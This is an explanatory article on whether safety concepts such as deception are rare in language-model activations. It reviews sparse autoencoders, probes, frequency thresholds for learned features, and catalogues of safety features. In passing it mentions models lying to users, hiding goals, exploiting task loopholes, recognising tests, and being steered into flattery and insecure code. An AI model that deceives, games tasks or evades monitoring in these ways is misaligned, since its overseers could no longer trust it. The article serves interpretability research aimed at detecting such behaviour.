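# Are safety-critical concepts rare in the activations of language models?

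## What does it mean for a concept to be rare in a model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, which later layers use. Activations encode what the model has computed about the text so far, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that people cannot read the raw numbers. Interpretability researchers build tools to read them, partly for safety. A model that deceives its user is unlikely to disclose it, so researchers would like to look for the deception in its activations. Many of them worry that the concepts they most need to find are too rare inside models for current tools to detect. Whether they are right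 depends a good deal on what "rare" means, and the word has at least four meanings here.

### Features and superposition

Most of these tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, called a *feature*, in the space of possible activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the text is about the bridge, the activation has a large component along that direction. If the text is also sad, the activation is roughly the bridge direction plus the sadness direction, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

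Models seem to use more features than an activation has numbers. This is the superposition hypothesis, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation of $n$ numbers, the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are feature directions, $m$ is much larger than $n$, and nearly all the strengths $a_j$ are zero on any given token. A tiny case shows why the zeros matter. Take an activation of two numbers, which is a point on a plane, and give it three features pointing 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. If two are active together, both their readings drop to 0.5 and the scheme starts to blur. Superposition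 works only while most features are absent most of the time. In that loose sense every feature is rare, and the worry is about features far rarer than the average one.

Researchers now disagree about how much superposition real models contain. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the classic evidence for it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a single neuron, one of the network's computing units, contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Perhaps researchers will need less untangling than they thought. But most current tools, as Shone and Dunlap note, still rely on learned features or chosen directions, and the worry is about those tools.

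### Sparse autoencoders and probes

The usual tool for splitting activations into features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first, without labels. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

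The function ReLU turns negative values into zero. A decoder then builds a copy $\mathbf{r}$ of the activation from a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$ and $F$ feature directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_F$, each weighted by its activity (with $f_i$ short for $f_i(\mathbf{x})$):

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{c} + f_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + f_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F \mathbf{d}_F$$

For a token in a sentence about San Francisco sights, the encoder might give 6 for the bridge, 2 for tourist attractions and 0 for almost everything else. The decoder would add six times the bridge direction to twice the tourism direction. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

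$$\text{loss} = \text{average over tokens of } \Big( |\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda \, \big( f_1 |\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F |\mathbf{d}_F| \big) \Big)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, with strength $\lambda$, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few features. The penalty includes the length of each direction, $|\mathbf{d}_i|$, because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the directions to compensate. The loss is an average over all the training tokens, and this averaging causes most of the difficulty with rare concepts.

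The set of features an SAE learns is its *dictionary*. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on a typical token. About 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, and the remaining 12 million or so are called *alive*.

To build a *probe*, a researcher picks one concept, such as false statements, collects activations from several hundred true statements and several hundred false ones, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is typically one direction and a threshold. The researcher can choose how often the concept appears in a probe's training data, whereas an SAE's training data contain it only as often as ordinary text does. But someone has to think of the concept beforehand and collect clean examples of it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes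 this dependence on curated data as the main weakness of probes, because it limits them when the mechanism is unknown.

### The argument from rarity

Laid out in steps, the worry is short:

1. Dictionaries learn common features first.
2. The concepts that matter for safety are rare.
3. So dictionaries miss the concepts that matter for safety.

The idea that common features come first has decent theoretical support. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats a dictionary as a fixed number of slots to allocate among features. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and features do not interfere with each other. Whenever feature $i$ is present, it adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary leaves it out, but only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if the dictionary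 includes it. Giving feature $i$ a slot therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so a dictionary with $N$ slots does best by including the $N$ most common features, regardless of what they mean.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that average reconstruction error can look good even when rare features are poorly reconstructed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic tests, is built with the same imbalance, so very frequent features dominate the loss.

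Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover rare features by using artificial data, where the true features are known. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active in each sample and frequencies ranging from roughly one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Although all four explained about 71% of the variance, three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones.

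When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, the three weaker SAEs still recovered almost nothing (one found 3 of 3,200 features), so rarity alone can't explain their failures. The effect of rarity is much clearer in TopK, which recovered 99.9% of features when frequencies were equal but 43% when they were unequal.

Michaud and colleagues also describe how even a very large dictionary could miss rare features. Some common concepts may form a curve or surface instead of a single direction, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss slightly by using more slots to cover that shape instead of representing rare features. In one of their simulations, a dictionary with 100 million slots captured only 3 million distinct features. Some of the shapes they tried did not have this effect, and they could not determine whether it occurs in SAEs trained on real models.

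The claim that safety concepts are rare has weaker support, since researchers tend to assume it. Muhamed and colleagues write that rare features "may represent potential risks or safety violations" and list detecting deception among the uses for their method, a kind of SAE specialised to one subject. The workshop abstract of *Decoding Dark Matter* states that SAEs often fail to capture "rare, yet crucial, features, especially those relevant to safety". Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, call safety "a low-frequency concept domain" in passing. Yet lying, manipulation and violence are common in novels, newspapers and court reports, which models learn from. Researchers therefore need to specify which safety concepts they mean and where those concepts are rare.

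### Olah's "dark matter"

The best-known version of the worry, which does not mention deception, comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. He set it out in the company's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a collection of informal notes meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Olah began with an SAE that had found 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which of its streets cross. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each of these has a feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE, probably more, and the missing features are correspondingly rarer in the data. Similarly, Claude could identify Olah, but the SAE was far from having a "Chris Olah" feature. Olah also suggested,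 more speculatively, that there could be many features that each serve to recall one memorised passage and are almost never active.

From this Olah drew the possibility that the vast majority of a model's features are so rare that researchers cannot observe them, a "dark matter" of interpretability. Dictionary learning is the telescope in this picture. It showed the brightest stars first, better instruments bring out fainter ones, and a large part of the sky may stay dark. Olah left open whether someone could make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient, in which case the limit would move. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, later put the possible total at "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", against 30 million found. (That 30 million appears to include the features that never fired, so the gap is wider than it looks.)

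The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a model has a separate direction for a coffee shop if it can answer questions about it. Templeton and colleagues note that a model could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A model might likewise represent a coffee shop by combining a street, a trade and a name, in which case the count of missing features would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

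Olah also wrote that these features may be the majority, "although less important, since they're uncommon", a qualification that later users of the argument tend to omit. It is surely right for explaining what a model does on an average token, because a feature that fires once in a billion tokens accounts for very little of the model's behaviour. But it is a poor guide to safety, where a single event can matter a great deal, which is why Muhamed and colleagues want to train against the worst case instead of the average. Olah's remark and the safety worry are compatible only because they rely on different measures of importance. The remark supports the idea that dictionaries run out of features before they reach the tail, the very many concepts that each occur very seldom, but it gives no reason to think that deception is one of those concepts.

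How much the tail matters also depends on the aim, since decomposing a model completely requires all of it but catching one kind of misbehaviour requires only one signal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted over the past year from full decomposition towards uses such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words.

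### Four senses of "rare"

*Text frequency* is how often a concept occurs in training text. The model and the SAE can be trained on different text, so a concept can have a different text frequency for each. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had one.

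*Firing frequency* is how often a feature is active on a given set of inputs, so it means little unless the inputs are specified. A feature for a model's refusals could be inactive on nearly all of Wikipedia but active in most runs of a test made up of harmful requests.

A concept can also make up only a *small share of the activation's size*, even if it is present on every token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations. A dictionary can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If features barely overlap, leaving one out adds about its frequency times its squared strength to the dictionary's loss, so omitting a feature active on one token in 1,000 at strength 1 adds as much loss as omitting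 one active on one token in 100,000 at strength 10.

Last, a concept may have *no dictionary feature of its own* in a particular SAE. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may be too small, its training text may be too narrow, or the model may divide the subject into different concepts than the researcher does. As the New York example shows, the reconstruction can still contain the information, spread over several features.

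Suppose a model lies to a user in one chat out of a million. Lying is still common in its training text, and a feature for lying as a topic will be active in many ordinary chats, such as when someone asks about a thriller or a cheating business partner. Suppose the model also has a separate feature that fires only when the model itself is lying. That feature would be extremely rare in ordinary chats. Templeton and colleagues used a ten-million-token sample to sort alive features from dead ones. With chats of 1,000 tokens, a sample that size would cover 10,000 chats and have about a 99% chance of missing the lie, in which case the feature would count as dead. Yet the same feature might fire in half the runs of a test designed to tempt the model into lying, and in the one ordinary chat where the model lies, it might be among the strongest signals in the activation.

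A model may have a separate feature for its own lying, or it may reuse the feature for lying as a topic, and experiments are needed to find out which. If it reuses the common feature, the concept is easy to find even though the model rarely lies, but it is hard to distinguish the model's own lie from a conversation about lies.

### Four kinds of safety concept

The concepts that safety researchers care about are too mixed for one verdict on rarity. Four kinds need separate treatment.

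A safety theme can be the topic of a text, as in a story about a character who lies to her sister. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet. They warned against inferring much from the existence of these features, because knowing about lies is different from being capable of lying and from actually lying.

A model's intentions and hidden goals concern what it is aiming at in the current exchange. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong with it. Even if the training text has many stories about cheats, it may contain nothing about the loophole this model exploits.

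Another kind of concept concerns a model's own situation. The main example is *evaluation awareness*, a model's representation that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where it had this representation without mentioning it. Text written before a model existed is unlikely to describe that model's tests, but the tests themselves may activate the representation repeatedly.

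Narrow hazardous facts are details that would help someone do serious damage, such as the steps for exploiting a particular software flaw. Shone and Dunlap (2026) study hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using models that other researchers had trained to forget it. Of the four kinds, narrow hazardous facts look most like Olah's coffee shops, because there are a very large number of them and few people write about each one.

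## How common must a concept be to get a feature of its own?

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a word has to be before a dictionary is likely to contain a feature for it. They trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and searched each one for features representing 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They picked concepts with single-word names that have few other meanings, and included both common and very rare names.

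### The frequency threshold

To look for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what activates each one. A human rater read the explanations and counted the concept as present if any of them named all or part of the concept as the feature's main subject. The rule was fairly strict. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, while one for those physicists and "especially" Feynman barely did.

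The researchers estimated each word's frequency by searching a stand-in for the SAE's training text for the word with a space on either side. This method is crude, since it counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses mentions right before a comma. Even so, common words nearly always had a feature and very rare ones nearly always lacked one. The share of words with a feature followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against frequency on a logarithmic scale, and the curve fell in roughly the same place for all four categories.

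The most useful number is the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature. For each dictionary it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features:

| Features in the dictionary | Alive features | One divided by alive features |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 million | about 1.03 million | about 970 per billion tokens |
| about 4 million | about 2.7 million | about 370 per billion tokens |
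| about 34 million | about 12 million | about 83 per billion tokens |

If a novel has 100,000 tokens, 83 occurrences per billion tokens is one mention per 120 novels. So the largest dictionary had features for some fairly obscure words.

Capturing much rarer concepts would probably take far more compute. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive features. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE must encounter each concept a fixed number of times during training, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so a dictionary with 83 times as many alive features would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute to train. This assumes the share of dead features stays the same. If 65% of features are dead, a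 dictionary with a billion alive features needs nearly three billion in total.

Why should the threshold be close to one over the number of features? Templeton and colleagues suggest, as speculation, a link to Zipf's law, the common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the first. Suppose a dictionary with $N$ slots gives them to the $N$ most common concepts, as in the slot argument of Michaud and colleagues. If the most common concept is present on a fraction $p_1$ of tokens, the last one to get a slot has frequency

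$$p_N = \frac{p_1}{N}$$

With $p_1$ a little below 1, this gives a threshold a little below $1/N$, as observed.

The figure for the largest dictionary is the least reliable of the three. In the ten-million-token sample used to separate alive features from dead ones, a word that occurs 83 times per billion tokens would appear 0.83 times on average and be missing about 44% of the time. Features usually fire on more than the bare word, so the real problem is probably smaller, but some of the roughly 22 million "dead" features may be good features for rare things. The problem mostly doesn't affect the two smaller dictionaries, because words near their thresholds should appear several times in the sample. These dictionaries follow the same curve, so the basic relationship probably holds.

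### Does the model lack the concept, or only the dictionary?

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They take this as a sign that the model has many more features than they extracted.

The paper acknowledges a confound. Its SAEs were trained on text very similar to the model's own training text, so a word that is rare in one is rare in the other, and either could be responsible for the missing feature. If the SAE's training text sets the threshold, researchers who care about a subject can collect more text about it and train a new SAE. If the model's training text sets it, the model may never have formed a direction for the concept, in which case training a new SAE would not help.

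Their own results partly separate the two. All three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model. A word that occurs 200 times per billion tokens probably has no feature in the smallest dictionary and probably has one in the largest, so the model must represent it. For words in that range, the limit is the dictionary's size. The results don't explain why some words get features before others as dictionaries grow. An SAE gains more from including a feature that is strong when active, and a model might represent familiar things more strongly than unfamiliar ones. In that case, the model's training text would still influence which words get features first.

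Sharkey and colleagues describe a refusal feature that SAEs trained on chats had and SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked, which suggests that the text an SAE is trained on matters a good deal. A reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum critique, gives a more extreme case, in which an SAE trained only on chess data learned only chess features. But the underlying model was also tuned on chess, so this example has the same confound as the boroughs.

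### Frequency and the model's own representations

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined models directly, without a dictionary. They used three open models whose training text researchers can search. These were OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, which have about 7 billion, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country and its capital, they counted how often the two halves of each fact occur together in the training text. They dropped one relation from the analysis because nearly three quarters of its answers were Antarctica.

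Their measure of linearity needs some explanation. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and $\mathbf{o}$ the final activation, from which the model produces "trumpet". Many layers of nonlinear computation lie between the two. For each relation, Merullo and colleagues used eight examples to estimate one matrix $W$ and one vector $\mathbf{b}$ that approximate all of that computation:

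$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

If the approximation is good, we should be able to use it to alter $\mathbf{s}$ so that the model answers "guitar" instead. The share of such edits that work is the relation's *causality* score, and Merullo and colleagues treat a relation that scores above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

Causality correlated strongly with how often, on average, the subject and object of a fact occur together ($r = 0.82$), and less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurs. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Perhaps larger models need fewer examples, though three models are too few to tell. Merullo and colleagues also tested versions of the OLMo models saved at eight points in training, between 41 billion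 and 2 trillion tokens. Even early in training, relations that had passed the threshold were very likely to be linear, so the total number of examples so far seems to matter more than when they occur in training.

Over 2 trillion tokens, 1,000 occurrences is a rate of 0.5 per billion. The even-odds point for the largest Claude dictionary was near 83 per billion, about 170 times as frequent. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different models, one is a count of pairs and the other of single words, and a map from musicians to instruments is not a feature in the dictionary's sense. Still, the gap is so wide that models probably form simple representations of concepts far too rare to get a slot in a dictionary. This supports Chris Olah's guess that models contain many features too rare for present dictionaries to find.

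The thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so an individual fact does not necessarily need 1,000 mentions. A model that has learned a linear map from common countries to their capitals might well apply it to an obscure country. Also, not every fact that a model knows has this linear form. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, although star and constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was just 44%. A method that looks for simple linear structure may therefore miss rare knowledge that the model has.

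### Concepts made from several features

A combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own, as a pair does for New York City. The smallest of the three Claude dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific than the original. Presumably, a small dictionary represents Alcatraz with a general San Francisco feature and features for prisons and islands, and only a larger dictionary has a feature for Alcatraz itself. Other features in the larger dictionaries seem to be new, such as a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones that had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

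A thousand features taken three at a time give about 166 million combinations, so a model could represent a billion things with fewer than a billion features. Commenters on the same forum critique disagree about how many features a model is likely to have. One guessed that a model with 70 billion parameters stores about 6 billion bits of memorized information, enough for 500 million features at 12 bits each. Another thought that the world has a lot of structure, which lets models store more knowledge with fewer memorized bits.

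A combination of features is less convenient for detection than a single feature. Suppose a researcher wants to find text about one east London council, but the dictionary has features only for London, the east side of a city and local government. Watching any one of these will produce mostly false alarms. But if each has strength 1 when present, their sum is 3 for the right text and at most 2 when one is absent, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the cases. A probe can learn such a sum from labelled examples without anyone knowing which features contribute. The researcher does need those examples, and the probe will still make mistakes on close cases such as a neighbouring council.

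All of this assumes that directions in a model's activations have fairly simple, additive effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour) that don't work this way. One vector steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. There are also pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task on their own but towards an unrelated task when added together. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, they don't show how often ordinary concepts behave the same way. But they are a reason to be less confident in counts of what a model knows that assume each direction stands for one concept.

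### Unexplained activation is not just rare features

The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Rare features might account for much of the rest. If frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the concepts ranked between 12 million and one billion would together make up about a fifth of all occurrences of the billion most common concepts, though each would be negligible alone.

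Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models. (They call this variance "dark matter", a term Olah uses for the features nobody has observed.) They computed the SAE's error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r}$, the activation minus its reconstruction, for about 247,000 activations. They then used 150,000 of them to fit a linear map from the activation to the error, and tested it on the rest. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe on the activation predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70–95% of its variance in most cases.

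They also found that large dictionaries mostly make large errors on the same tokens as small ones. If the errors came mainly from individual missing concepts, one might expect a larger dictionary to correct the errors on tokens where its new concepts occur and leave the rest unchanged. The pattern looks more like a widespread error that shrinks gradually as dictionaries grow.

Engels and colleagues place missing features in the linearly predictable part of an SAE's error, because that part shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers they examined, the part that no linear map could predict stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different sizes, provided that the number of active features per token was similar. When they trained new SAEs on that part, the reconstructions were worse and the features less interpretable than for the linear part. Extrapolating the trends,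 they expect some linear error to persist even in very large dictionaries. A dictionary can therefore have a large error without missing many rare concepts.

### What readable neurons add

Recent work on neurons might avoid this problem, because a neuron is part of the model and exists whether or not a dictionary had enough examples to learn it. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only about 2–4% remain unexplained.

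A neuron that represents only one concept can still represent a broad one. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles the splitting of the San Francisco feature, except that it happens inside the model. If language models behave similarly, a rare concept will often share a neuron with more common, related concepts.

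Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Colorado neuron that has a second, rare mode for tornadoes. In these cases, the model specifies the narrow fact through several broader neurons rather than one dedicated to it.

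Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. From such a description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Researchers can use this method to learn what strongly activates a neuron, even if natural text almost never does.

None of these studies measured how representation depends on a concept's frequency. The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes closest. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, its average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But an average can hide serious damage to rare concepts, as it can with an SAE's loss. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token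 but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That dispute is about how many neurons a token requires, and its outcome need not change how rare a concept can be and still have a neuron.

The neuron results and the dictionaries also concern different parts of the model. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, the running activation to which each layer adds its output. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to fit extra features into the residual stream even though their neurons stay readable. If that is right, a model with readable neurons can still have many rare features in its residual stream that dictionaries miss. The neuron results make it more plausible that models build rare concepts out of common parts, but they don't change how common a concept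 must be to get its own dictionary feature.

### From words to themes and intentions

The Claude dictionaries contain features for deception and power-seeking, but the frequency analysis covered only things with one-word names. Merullo and colleagues also left looser associations for later work. For example, models link pilots with men, but "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris", so it is unclear what to count.

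A theme such as lying is even harder to count with a word search. Searching for "lied" finds some of the relevant text but misses a story in which a character hides a letter from her husband, so the theme's true frequency must be higher than the count for any single word. If only one document in a thousand mentioned lying, once each, and documents were 1,000 tokens long, the theme would occur 1,000 times per billion tokens. That is about the frequency at which a concept has even odds of getting its own feature in the smallest Claude dictionary, and 12 times the frequency needed for even odds in the largest. Lying is surely more common than that in ordinary writing. If the rule for fruits and cities applies to themes at all, broad safety themes should easily be common enough to get features, though narrow hazardous facts may not be.

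The rule is much harder to apply to a model's own intentions, because the frequency depends on which passages count. No passage in the training text is an instance of this particular model intending to mislead its user, so by that count the frequency is practically zero. But if the model represents its own intentions with the same features it uses for people's intentions, the relevant frequency is that of human scheming in general, which is much higher.

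## Are deception, manipulation and harm rare as topics?

Word counts give a rough idea of how common lying and violence are in ordinary writing.

### Counting the words

The largest Claude dictionary has even odds of containing a feature for a word that occurs about 83 times per billion tokens. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that C4, a collection of web pages used to train language models, contains about 365 million documents and 154 billion tokens. A word needs only about 12,700 mentions in C4 to reach that frequency, or one for every 29,000 documents.

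Wiktionary's *Frequency lists/English* include one for Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books. Several words connected with deceit and violence are among the most common in it:

| Word | Occurrences per billion words | Multiple of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| secret | 111,700 | 1,350 |
| lie | 89,800 | 1,080 |
| killed | 86,000 | 1,040 |
| lying | 76,600 | 920 |
| lies | 67,600 | 810 |
| false | 63,900 | 770 |

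(A word is usually a little more than one token, so the rates per billion tokens would be somewhat lower, but not by enough to matter here.)

"Deceive", "betray" and "manipulate" are presumably less common than "lie", but they could be hundreds of times less common and still pass. For a sense of scale, ConceptNet, a language-data project, gives scores for some unusual words, based on books, Wikipedia, Twitter, television subtitles and other text. The scores are Zipf frequencies, which WordDisk's *Word Frequencies* defines as

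$$Z = \log_{10}(\text{occurrences per billion words})$$

The threshold for the largest dictionary, 83 per billion, is 1.92 on this scale. That is between "heffalumps" (1.78), the imaginary elephants in *Winnie-the-Pooh*, and "narwhals" (2.1). The threshold for the smallest dictionary, about 970 per billion, is almost exactly the frequency of "giraffes" (3.0). It would be very surprising if people wrote about betrayal less often than about giraffes. "Bioweapon" is less clear. It is a modern, fairly technical word and could plausibly be about as rare as "narwhals", though writers also use "biological weapons", "germ warfare" and "anthrax".

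Word counts can overstate or understate how common a topic is. They overstate it when a word has several senses, as most do. For example, people lie in bed, and engineers manipulate levers. This hardly matters for "lie", since the falsehood sense would pass the threshold even if it accounted for only one use in a thousand. Duplicates also inflate the counts. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, another training collection, are copies. In Project Gutenberg, "Gutenberg" is more common than "death", presumably because of the licence text in each file.

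The undercount is probably larger still, because an English word search misses text in other languages as well as passages that show deceit without naming it. Many of Claude's features respond to the same concept across languages. Elazar and colleagues looked for one kind of harm more directly, and found that toxic language was highly prevalent in training collections.

A high count doesn't guarantee a useful feature. Ten question marks in a row occur about 9 million times in C4, or roughly 59,000 times per billion tokens, not far below the rate for "lies" in old books. A concept can get into a dictionary because it is frequent, but researchers still have to look for its feature and work out what it represents.

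### The safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues had too many features to read through, so they searched for safety features by hand. Their basic method was to write a prompt about a concept and look at which features were most active, using labels that a model had written. The most active features were often about punctuation or particular words, so they used several prompts on the same theme and kept the features that were active on all of them but inactive on contrasting prompts. Sometimes they asked Claude to write the examples, such as stories of AIs pretending to be good. To find features for unsafe code, they trained a linear classifier on feature activity over a small set of secure and vulnerable programs.

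Some of what they found, by dictionary size:

| Subject | About 1 million features | About 34 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | secrecy; betrayal; seeming benign but being dangerous | treacherous turns; biding one's time; lying about what one has done |
| Flattery | sycophantic praise | sarcastic praise |
| Software | unsafe code; phishing attacks | backdoors (hidden ways into a system) |
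| Power | villainous plots to take over the world | expressions of a desire to seize power |
| Weapons | biological weapons; steps in building a nuclear weapon | modifying viruses to spread more easily; terrorist use of biological weapons |

The table is not a reliable ranking of topics by frequency, even though it lists a secrecy feature from the smallest dictionary and a treacherous-turn feature only from the largest. The paper's appendix lists 90 features, of which 22 come from the smallest dictionary, 68 from the largest and none from the middle one. The middle dictionary has more than twice as many alive features as the smallest, so it would be very surprising if it had none for betrayal or biological weapons. Its absence from the list almost certainly reflects where the researchers looked. The smallest dictionary may well likewise have a feature for treacherous turns or backdoors that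 nobody reported.

Finding a feature for a concept is better evidence of how common the concept is than not finding one. If the frequency rule for single words also holds for themes, a concept with a feature in the smallest dictionary probably occurs on the order of 1,000 times per billion tokens. Biological weapons would then be common enough as a topic, even if the word "bioweapon" is rare. But the inference is weak for any one concept, because some concepts below the threshold also get features, and a list of successful searches will include them.

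The text that activates these features most strongly is also more mundane than their labels suggest. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI that has behaved well turns on people because it has become strong enough to succeed. The top examples for Claude's treacherous-turn feature include a company that changes its behaviour once an acquisition goes through, and an internet platform that adds advertisements after becoming dominant. The feature for biding one's time fires on text about a man who "held his peace for nearly ten years" before seeking revenge. Because these are ordinary human themes, it is much less surprising that the features exist.

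Templeton and colleagues also think that pretraining, the main stage of training on a large and varied body of text, should produce all of these features, because the model has surely seen "countless stories of humans betraying each other, of sycophantic yes-men, of killer robots". Of the 90 features, 11 concern the dangers of AI, including one for Universal Paperclips, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. The text used to train the dictionaries contained no chats in which Claude acts as an assistant, so the dictionaries must have learned all of these themes from other writing.

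The features also influence what Claude writes. When the sycophantic-praise feature was held at five times its highest observed value, Claude congratulated a user on inventing the phrase "stop and smell the roses". It wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw, when the unsafe-code feature was held at the same multiple. These experiments confirm that the labels are roughly right, but forcing a feature far above its normal range doesn't measure how often it fires.

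Many features respond both to discussion of a concept and to instances of it. The unsafe-code feature fires on essays about security vulnerabilities, on vulnerable code, and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Templeton and colleagues hope that a dictionary trained on text that discusses a danger will therefore catch specific cases of it, including rare ones, though they describe this evidence as very preliminary. If they are right, detecting a rare kind of vulnerability depends on how common the broader subject is in the training text.

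### The 1,758 features of Safe-SAIL

Weng and colleagues built a much larger catalogue, covering subjects that content moderators worry about: pornography, politics, violence and terror. They trained SAEs on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and identified 1,758 features that they count as related to safety.

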